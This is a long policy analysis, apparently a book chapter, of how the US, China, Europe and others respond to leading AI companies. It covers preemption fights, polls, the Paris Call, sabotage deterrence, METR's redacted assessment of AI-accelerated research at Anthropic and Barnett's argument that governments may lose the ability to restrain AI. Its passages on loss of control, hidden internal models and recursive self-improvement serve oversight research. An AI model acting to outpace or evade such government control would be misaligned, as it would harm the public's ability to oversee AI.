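The industry wants federal law to set something close to a ceiling on state AI rules, so that companies face one set of rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department team to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*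 (2026) covers the dispute after the order.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a compromise. Their 269-page draft would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group also objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

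The two members introduced another bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and would stop states from adding their own rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan released a revised outline that would make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. It would also require companies to disclose their use of AI to build new AI with little human involvement, and to submit that use to audits. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

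This is the best evidence that division has weakened the response. Both authors wanted outside audits and incident reports, from which the government could learn what the leading companies are doing. They are deadlocked over what should happen to state law, a question that has little to do with how dangerous the companies are. But five months is not long for a major bill, and Trahan may think she can get better terms from the new House.

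Disagreement on this question does not strictly follow party lines. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, wants AI companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, and opposes a federal freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). On 22 November the National Governors Association, which represents governors of both parties, asked Congress to handle national and international risks and leave states in charge of how people use AI in areas such as consumer protection (PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*).

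Federal deadlock has left the states free to act. By the industry's count, they enacted 131 AI laws in 2025, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad one in 2026 after a trade group asked him to veto it. But Colorado, facing lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, replaced its 2024 law before any court had ruled. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). Federal division therefore did not always protect the companies, but it left each state alone to face them and sometimes the federal government.

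### Worried voters with other priorities

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation, polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said too fast. The margin of error for Republicans was 4.7 points (AP-NORC, 2026), so the true figure for them could be just under half.

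Voters also share some goals. About eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, with similar results in both parties. The parties differ on tradeoffs, with Republicans putting more weight on economic growth and competition with China and Democrats more on environmental harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

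Broad worry about AI may not produce a law if voters care more about something else. AP-NORC surveyed 1,119 adults on 8–12 October, and 80% of the registered voters among them wanted lower living costs to be one of Congress's highest priorities (Outlook India's *Trump Agenda Trails Cost Of Living And Iran War In Voters’ Priorities*). Only about four in ten wanted the same priority for new AI laws, according to La Nación's *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*. A senator who promises cheaper petrol but ignores AI may keep the votes of people worried about both.

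Voters who worry about AI can also disagree about what to do. Suppose 60 out of 100 voters want Congress to restrain AI companies. Of these, 25 want audits, 20 want to stop new data centres and 15 want public ownership. If each group supports only its own remedy, the most popular one loses 75 to 25, even though most voters want Congress to act.

Exit polls in November suggested that AI mattered more than the October survey implied. In one, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The questions differ, however, and a voter could call AI a major factor but still rank it below prices. Concern about data centres is also partly about prices, because people blame them for higher electricity bills. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters opposed building a data centre in their own community.

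On the narrower issue of data centres, worry did lead to action. Voters sided against them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan. Pepper Culpepper's work on public attention would predict this result, because the remedy was simple, the cost was visible, and opposition crossed party lines. But refusing a building permit does not limit what a company can do with its best model. It may move the computers to another county, or raise costs for smaller developers as much as for the leaders.

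Americans also lack a public body they trust to act for them. In the September poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026) reports a January 2026 Gallup finding that 32% of Americans considered the government and its politicians the country's top problem. On these measures, the parties' voters have similar worries but little confidence in the institutions that would have to respond. That distrust would matter more if restraining a company required voters to pay higher taxes or join the army.

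### The economy's dependence on AI

Spending related to AI accounted for about 38% of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis analysis cited by Futurism, though some economists dispute the calculation. If the economy grew by 2% in a year, 38% of that growth would be about three-quarters of a percentage point. Losing that much growth would not in itself cause a recession, but few presidents would choose to lose it before an election.

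The risk of a fall in share prices is another reason for the government to be cautious. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November. Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors to take him back, which they did eleven days after he left. Trump and Vance may have feared a wider fall in the market, or they may have acted because of Huang's close relationship with Trump. Democratic senators have promised to find out which.

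Leniency towards AI companies is also politically risky. In the September poll 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and six weeks later his party lost both houses of Congress. The war with Iran and the cost of living had more to do with that defeat, but it suggests that voters may punish a government for failing to restrict AI companies, just as investors may punish it for restricting them. A slump in AI investment would do immediate harm, while the benefit of preventing a company from becoming too powerful might never be visible. Governments are therefore highly vulnerable, which probably favours inaction.

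### Other reasons for a weak response

Leaders might hold back because they do not know how serious the danger is. In June, *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, argued that taking half the companies' shares made no sense because AI was neither disrupting the labour market nor greatly raising productivity. Uncertainty is a good reason to avoid a remedy that would be hard to reverse, but not to avoid audits, which would reduce the uncertainty. The June draft ran into trouble over state laws rather than over uncertainty about the danger.

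Trump gives fear of losing to China as his reason, and that may well explain his resistance to general rules, but it does not explain the rest of his administration's conduct. A government guided mainly by that fear would hardly have approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to Chinese buyers, or switched off one of the best models made by its own leading company for 18 days. Officials could answer that selling chips protects American market share, but Republicans in Congress who share the fear of China have not accepted that argument.

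The third explanation is that no company yet had a secure lead for the government to counter, because three companies were still trading first place in the autumn of 2026. This is a better explanation than division for why Washington has not tried to shrink any AI company, since even a united Congress might have left their size alone.

It does not explain the delay over audits and incident reports, which would be useful because the companies may not stay close to one another. So far, division has probably limited the United States' knowledge of what the companies are doing more than its control over them.

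## How have other governments responded to the lead of American AI companies?

The US government can order Anthropic or OpenAI to withdraw a model. Other governments can only set rules for the business that either company does on their territory. Balance-of-power theory assumes anarchy, in which no actor has authority over the others. That assumption therefore holds between a state and a foreign company, though not between a state and its own companies.

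An American company's lead also adds to American power, because the US government can use the company's models and decide who else may use them. In June 2026 Anthropic wanted to sell Fable 5 abroad, but a licence order stopped it. Either the company or the US government can refuse a foreign customer. Other governments therefore care little whether Anthropic or OpenAI is ahead. They care more about the gap between the American companies as a group and the best system they could get elsewhere, which Raschka in December put at about three months.

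American AI companies can still act independently of the US government, as Anthropic did when it refused the Pentagon's terms. They also all want foreign customers, which gives those customers' governments some bargaining power.

Countries see the American lead as more or less dangerous depending on their relations with the United States, as Stephen Walt's theory of threat would predict. The Cairo Review cites reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks, and notes that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the agency. China has reason to fear that the models will be used against it, while most American allies have more reason to fear losing access to them.

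### China

Chinese officials can direct an AI company without owning it. They register models before release, review companies' cybersecurity and handling of data, influence what state-owned firms buy, and help decide who gets computing power. The Cairo Review calls this state steering and argues that it leaves Beijing little need to seize companies. A takeover could also drive away the researchers and entrepreneurs who make a company worth controlling. Officials' treatment of Ant Group had already shown private companies how far the state could go without nationalizing them.

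The Chinese state also supplies money and customers. The agency that supervises central state-owned companies has pushed them to build more computing capacity, and the current five-year plan provides for public purchases and leasing of computing services. In early 2025 the Bank of China proposed $137 billion for AI infrastructure, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*.

Beijing's spending on computing is internal balancing to the extent that it is meant to offset American strength. The official slogan that AI should be "self-reliant and controllable" suggests that this is part of the aim. Self-reliance means depending less on foreign suppliers, and control means that the Chinese state can govern the systems that matter most. But an official programme called AI Plus aims to spread AI through industry and public services, and a government interested only in economic growth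 would pay for much of the same computing.

Open-weight models are China's most direct challenge to the American companies' hold on foreign customers. The Cairo Review expects the June order to make such models more attractive, even where they are less capable, because buyers can rely on keeping them. Their appeal does not reduce the American companies' lead in capability, and American developers can study the published models too.

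On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. In June, by contrast, the US Commerce Department had treated remote use as an export. The Chinese draft also exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

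| Chinese measure | As an answer to American companies | As discipline for Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Public computing and purchasing | Helps Chinese developers catch up | Makes them more dependent on officials |
| Support for open-weight models | Gives foreign customers an alternative | Little |
| Registration and security reviews | Little | Lets officials delay or change a product |
| Proposed export controls | Could keep some Chinese techniques from American rivals | Limits what companies may take abroad |

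China's export controls would mainly discipline Chinese companies, which would need the licences. Beijing could also use them to bargain if foreign customers came to depend on Chinese models. A country that switched from Claude to a downloaded Chinese model would be safe from an American shutdown, but Beijing would have some say over whether it got the next version.

An American breakthrough could lead Beijing to tighten its control over Chinese AI companies. The Cairo Review lists several possible triggers, including an American laboratory crossing a dangerous threshold while China still relies on private companies with different priorities. Another is a Chinese company becoming indispensable while resisting official guidance, and Ben Thompson expects any government to act in a similar situation. Even then, according to the article, Beijing would probably impose stricter licensing and compulsory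 government access before any formal seizure.

### Europe and Canada after the June order

The European Commission first responded to losing Fable 5 by asking for equal treatment. Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models* reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said emergency measures should "not be discriminatory against partners" and called the shutdown another illustration of why Europe needed more technological sovereignty. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed excessive reliance on a few models, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *UE sobre veto de EUA a estrangeiros em IA*.

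Days later, at the G7 summit in France, President Emmanuel Macron urged Washington to share its most advanced AI and asked democracies to regulate it together (SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*). A Reuters report carried by Euronext describes a plan to give "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to the models for cyber defence. Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared someone might switch it off at any moment.

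The governments made these requests to secure use of the technology, not to balance against the leader, and success might make them more dependent on it. The controls also ended after 18 days, which removed much of the pressure to do something more expensive.

European researchers disagreed about how Europe should respond, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", meaning joint investment on the scale that created Europe's aircraft maker. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not build a competitor to Fable 5 and should instead secure access through contracts tied to data centre investment and backed by credible trade threats.

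A contract alone would not have helped in June, because Anthropic had to obey the US order whatever it had promised its customers. The trade threat is therefore the essential part of Röttger's proposal. Europe could threaten to withhold the machines that print the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. But doing so would also hurt ASML and the European industries that need the chips, and most European governments rely on American military protection.

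Joint investment is difficult for a different reason, which is that each country would prefer the others to pay. Suppose, for illustration, that a European frontier model would cost 50 and be worth 20 to each of five countries. The project is worthwhile for the group, which would gain 100, but no country would pay 50 alone to gain 20. If the model has to stay near the frontier, the countries must reach the same agreement again every year.

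Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen told a German science press service that Europe lacked large data centres and enough electricity, and that Mistral, the leading French developer, had "fallen far behind" over two years. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen said he wanted several European suppliers because commercial companies may stop releasing open-weight models.

Hein's warning also applies to the cheapest option, downloading other countries' models. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government holding a model's weights controls that capability on its own terms, which is true of the model it already has. Grogan also claims that expensive training no longer gives companies a lasting advantage, but this looks doubtful after a year in which the best closed models stayed months ahead. A government that stopped receiving new weights would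 therefore fall steadily behind.

Canada announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, a domestic AI developer, before its autumn budget, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. Carney said Canada would not wait for people it did not know or trust to decide the future of AI. The investment resembles what Christopher Layne called leash-slipping, in which an ally tries to depend less on the leader. But $1.6 billion is less than 1% of what the American AI industry spends in a year.

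Europe's best-known pledges are larger but came before the June order, so they cannot be a response to it. In February 2025, France announced $112 billion of AI investment, most of it from private and foreign investors. The same month, the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion, including €20 billion for very large AI data centres. These totals cover several years and combine government spending with money that governments hope others will spend.

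### European law against American companies

The European Union has more power over American companies as a regulator than as a competitor, because those companies want to sell to its 450 million people. In February 2026 the European Commission told Meta that it intended to make the company readmit rival chatbots to WhatsApp while an antitrust investigation continued. A month earlier it had opened proceedings under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest online platforms, to specify how Google must share search data and open its Android phone system to competing AI services.

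Both cases concern companies that might use an existing monopoly to win the market for AI. Neither would make a leading model less capable or require its developer to share it. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the obvious beneficiaries, and OpenAI may also benefit from the American order against Google. These measures could therefore spread power among American companies while leaving Europe just as dependent on them.

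The EU's AI Act regulates the models more directly, requiring developers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, argues that politicians are losing control of the companies, not the technology. He thinks consistently enforcing existing European law and laws against hacking, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions, would quickly end irresponsible conduct, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*.

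Spielkamp is right that a fine needs no new treaty, but a company can respond by keeping a product out of Europe. A harsh penalty might therefore deprive Europeans of the access their governments asked for in June. The law also governs a developer's conduct without limiting how far ahead the developer may get.

### The September call, the Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

In autumn 2026, governments outside the United States and China turned to joint statements. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched the first, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, on 21 September. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing before release and a possible international body to check compliance. Germany, Canada and Australia signed, but the United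 States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not. According to *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026), the statement does not create an agency or a testing requirement, or define the capability thresholds at which governments would meet.

Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists the signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. A day later, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but left out one company, Sakana AI. The declaration was open to new endorsements, which may explain the extra governments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took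 part in the meeting, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). The German news agency dpa-AFX found no official EU representative on the list of participants (*Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen*).

The companies promised to disclose what their models can do, support outside evaluation "where appropriate", and be able to shut a model down, including while they train it or use it internally. They also promised to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. That promise adds little to Anthropic's and OpenAI's obligations in the United States, because federal law sets hardly any such standards. The declaration is not binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law specialist at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to its contents but that it would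 not work without regulators to follow it up.

Britain has proposed a broader agreement but has not yet written it. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies, to seek a Manchester Compact. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and use of AI for public benefit. The summit would take place in November 2027, and Burnham admitted that the world could not wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

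The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement there would cover the countries that the earlier statements did not. But the group works by consensus, so either country could block an agreement. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. The G20's 2019 AI principles were not binding. Turobov (2025), in *The G20’s Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, examined 71 of the group's documents and found that none described AI as a race or rivalry. Turobov takes this as a sign of durable cooperation, but it may only mean that the members leave out what they disagree about.

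These efforts are weak as coalitions against American AI power. External balancing would mean pooling computing power, building a model together, or agreeing to restrict American companies' sales unless they met common terms. The Paris signatories did none of this, and two of the companies that a balancing coalition would try to check also signed. Most of the Paris Call concerns cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI. Governments would have reason to worry about those dangers wherever the leading companies were based, so the Paris Call is a poor example even of soft balancing.

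Buck-passing describes part of the response. Only Washington can compel the leading companies to change what they do in the United States, and a government that signs a declaration and spends nothing is relying on Washington to do so. That is risky when the US president rejects the task. But the term applies only to governments that could act themselves. Sierra Leone could not build a frontier model or impose a fine large enough to influence OpenAI, so its inaction is not underbalancing in Randall Schweller's sense. Germany, France and Britain could do considerably more together than they have.

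Britain also studies advanced AI itself, through its AI Security Institute. The Associated Press reports that the institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, which receives some $10 million a year, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. This helps everyone detect dangerous models, but the budget of about $80 million a year pays for studying other countries' AI, not for developing an alternative.

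### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Rival states might also prevent dominance by threatening to disable the project that would lead to it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

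Hendrycks and colleagues start from the same anarchy as Waltz. Suppose one state comes close to superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It could lose control of the system, which would endanger every other state, or keep control and perhaps gain weapons that leave its rivals at its mercy. Either way, its rivals have reason to stop the project. Hendrycks and colleagues also think that sabotage, by cyberattack or in the extreme by force, is easy compared with building such a system. A state that expects sabotage has less to gain from a bid for dominance, so it may not attempt one.

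They believe this situation already exists, but that states must work to keep it stable. They recommend that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, let rivals see some of what happens in data centres, and build those centres away from cities.

The threat works only if the leader believes that a rival would carry it out. Suppose a rival rates the harm from American dominance at 100 units, thinks a project has a 10% chance of leading to that dominance, and expects sabotage to succeed half the time. Sabotage would prevent an expected 5 units of harm. If American retaliation would do the rival 20 units of harm, it should do nothing, and American leaders can ignore its threats. If the chance of dominance rises to 60%, sabotage would prevent an expected 30 units of harm, and the threat becomes credible. A rival may therefore be willing to act only when the project is nearly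 finished, and may not recognise when that is.

Nuclear deterrence has less of this difficulty because it threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can see. Sabotage would be a first strike against research in peacetime, and AI improves gradually, with no obvious threshold for acting. Sabotage may also only delay a project that has copies of its model in several places, and fear of sabotage could persuade the leader to work faster and more secretly.

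Past responses to nuclear programs partly support these doubts. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but both were much weaker states. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in the early 1960s, as did the Soviet Union in 1969, but neither did so. Few governments could credibly threaten the United States, and its allies would be very unlikely to try, so in practice the proposal concerns China and perhaps Russia.

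Private ownership also complicates deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues write about states bidding for dominance but acknowledge that large corporations are financing the projects. An American chief executive could start a dangerous training run and expose the whole country to the risk of a Chinese response. Deterrence would then work only if Washington restrained the company, which might give a divided US government a reason to supervise its AI companies that it has not found in domestic politics. Washington might instead put the company's data centres under military protection, and China would probably take that as proof that the project had always been a weapons programme.

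## Would a government know in time, and could it still act?

A rival state that threatens to sabotage an American AI project has to know how close the project is to success. The US government needs to know the same thing if it wants to restrain the company behind the project. It could fail to notice a dangerous lead, take too long to decide what to do, or decide in time but find that its orders no longer have much effect.

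### Models that outsiders never see

Because a company can use a new model for its own research long before selling it, tests of products on sale can miss an acceleration in AI progress. In August 2026 Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speed-up, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Yet Anthropic finished training three models, codenamed Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October, and all three were still internal in early November, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. Anthropic had disclosed Model 2 in August but had no plans to release it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

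If a company is progressing twice as fast as before and its products are four months behind its internal models, officials who see only the products miss progress that would previously have taken eight months.

The best public evidence about one company's internal progress comes from METR, which published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Its researchers worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and the efficiency of training methods, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

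METR found that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, measured on an index of tests (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Its overall judgement was that the pace had doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, though this figure is very uncertain.

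In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model reported a much more dramatic effect, estimating that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a faster programmer does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR's own index may also exaggerate the improvement, because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look better.

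Anthropic's newer, unreleased models made the acceleration much easier to see, raising its earlier published estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed, as Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* acknowledges (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems).

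Readers cannot check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Their agreement allowed METR to disclose only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. The conclusions did depend on it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to the statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a serious reason, but withholding the causes also protects a trade secret.

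Outside reviews can be more open than this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it noted. But that study looked at whether AI agents might act against their developers' wishes, and the answer is less useful to a competitor than a list of what makes research faster.

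METR also read the public and private versions of the risk report Anthropic issued in August. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An official relying on the public version would therefore have underestimated the company's pace. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full assessment, which it could do without passing a law.

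Congress could not tell from even the full assessment whether Anthropic's lead is growing, because METR studied only one company. If OpenAI and Google have also doubled their pace, Anthropic is no further ahead in time than it was. Otherwise, its lead grows each month by about a month of progress at the old pace. Finding out would require examining all three companies in the same way.

### What the NSA knew first

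The US government learned of one hidden capability before the public did. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly reported the findings to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Neither company sees an immediate threat to the public, but both plan to finish moving their own systems to newer cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

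Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) had called for a faster move to the newer systems. It revealed that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of cryptography in current use, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026). Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The attacks it described did not affect any system in use, so keeping them secret would not have protected anyone.

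This case is encouraging, but officials knew because the companies told them. The circumstances also favoured honesty, because two competitors had made similar discoveries and a company that kept quiet could expect the other to speak. A company far ahead of its competitors would not have had that worry, and could have used such a weakness to read other people's messages.

Telling the NSA is also different from telling the whole government. Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, distrusts the NSA because it once promoted a flawed random number generator that became part of a federal encryption standard. In 2015 the House voted 383 to 43 for his amendment to stop the standards agency from consulting the NSA on weakening encryption, but the final bill left it out. The NSA both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, so it may not want every weakness fixed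 at once.

How the government used its knowledge is less clear. According to news reports, the NSA asked the companies to pause their cryptography research. The companies' statement does not mention the request, and AFP took the statement to mean that testing was continuing (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, 2026). *It's About Keeping It From You* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) relays an Axios report that the NSA examines unreleased models far more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If Axios is right, officials have more influence over releases than the published measures suggest, but outsiders cannot judge whether they use it to prevent misuse, gain an intelligence advantage or favour one company.

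### Deciding while the models improve

According to IFP, the length of the software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person, has been doubling roughly every seven months. That gives a rough way to compare the speed of government procedures with the speed of AI progress.

| Procedure | Example | Time | Growth in task length at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order | Export letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | About a day | Negligible |
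| New law | FRONTIER Act, introduced July 2026 | Over four months so far, not passed | 1.6 times |
| Court review | Anthropic's case before Judge Lin, from the Pentagon's risk memo to the main ruling | Almost six months | 1.8 times |
| Antitrust case | Google, from lawsuit to remedies in force | 5 years and 3 months | About 500 times |

The last figure assumes that the trend held throughout, and a longer task is not proportionally more dangerous. Still, if models could do an hour's work when a case like Google's began, they could do about three months' work by the time the remedy took effect, and that remedy would be designed for the market as it was five years earlier.

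Courts can act sooner when the harm is immediate, and Lin suspended the Pentagon's first designation within weeks. But that speed helped a company resist the government. A government that wants to restrain a company has no equally quick way to create a legal power it lacks. The June emergency order came quickly partly because Commerce stretched an old legal power, and it did nothing to limit training.

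Disputes over who should decide cause further delay. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) describes intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department competing in May for control of model testing. The draft order that Trump postponed would have assigned the classified tests to the NSA and had civilian bodies help define which models the order covered. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that by October outsiders still did not know which models the administration's testing framework applied to or who had access to the framework.

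The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), relaying Axios, reports that the framework requires participating companies to limit their own employees' use of a new model for 30 days during a review. Most testing before release does not address internal use. The rule would give officials a month to examine a model before it could do much to speed up research, but companies take part voluntarily.

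### Barnett's closing window

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of human extinction from AI, asks what would happen if governments decided to act but could not. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) defines the option to restrain AI as major governments' ability to impose sufficient restrictions if they came to believe that further development posed unacceptable risks.

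Under the severe restrictions he has in mind, states would forbid training runs above a certain amount of computing power, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that makes training cheaper and inspect one another. People could keep using existing models that were not catastrophically dangerous.

The plan focuses on training because training a model is much easier to detect than running one. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a handful to run. Barnett describes four ways governments could lose control.

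Tracking AI chips is still practical today because a few factories make almost all the best ones, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. But chips might spread too widely to track, through smuggling, ordinary sales or secret military stockpiles.

Training might stop needing large data centres. Estimates suggest that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, in two years it would need somewhere between about 11,000 chips, which inspectors would be very unlikely to miss, and about 28. Developers might also learn to divide one training run among many small sites.

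A company might train a catastrophically dangerous model before anyone restrains it. A model's weights can fit on a cheap portable drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. Even if the company deleted every copy, it might be unable to prove this to China. If somebody published or stole the weights, governments would have to watch every computer that could run them.

Politics might make restraint impossible even where it is technically feasible. Voters and armies may come to depend on AI, companies may lobby against limits, and rival states may refuse inspections. However, Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

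Barnett rates better algorithms and the creation or release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, the spread of hardware as difficult to reverse, and company influence as reversible. These ratings are one researcher's judgements, and the wide range for algorithmic progress shows how little anyone knows about the time available. Barnett concedes that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. His argument depends on the preparations being fairly cheap, because the same uncertainty could otherwise support waiting.

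### Controlling a technology and controlling a company

Barnett is concerned with a government's power over AI anywhere in the world. Some of the developments he fears would actually help a government that is worried about one company's lead.

| Development | Effect on control of the technology | Effect on control of the leading company |
|---|---|---|
| Developers publish the weights of strong models | Weaker, because nobody can recall the copies | Stronger, because customers have an alternative |
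| Many organisations acquire advanced chips | Weaker, because inspectors have more sites to find | Stronger, if some of them train competing models |
| Published research makes training cheaper | Weaker | Stronger, because new competitors need less money |
| The leader keeps its best methods secret | Stronger while the secret lasts | Weaker |
| The state builds its work around the leader's model | Weaker, because limits would disrupt public services | Weaker, because the company could withdraw the model |

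Policies can therefore have opposite effects on the two problems. Barnett suggests limiting direct chip sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power from large cloud companies. Inspectors would have fewer places to watch, but smaller developers would depend on firms such as Amazon and Google. IFP wants the government to stop foreign companies from copying American models by distillation. That would give the government more time to manage the risks but also protect leading American companies from some of their cheapest competition.

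Barnett's rating of company influence as reversible looks optimistic, because a government's dependence on a company may not be reversible. Congress can outlaw a donation, but the government could not replace SpaceX's rockets when the president wanted to punish the company's owner. A company whose AI ran the police and the army would be even harder to replace. Such dependence can grow even while the technology as a whole remains easy to track.

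### Building powers before they are needed

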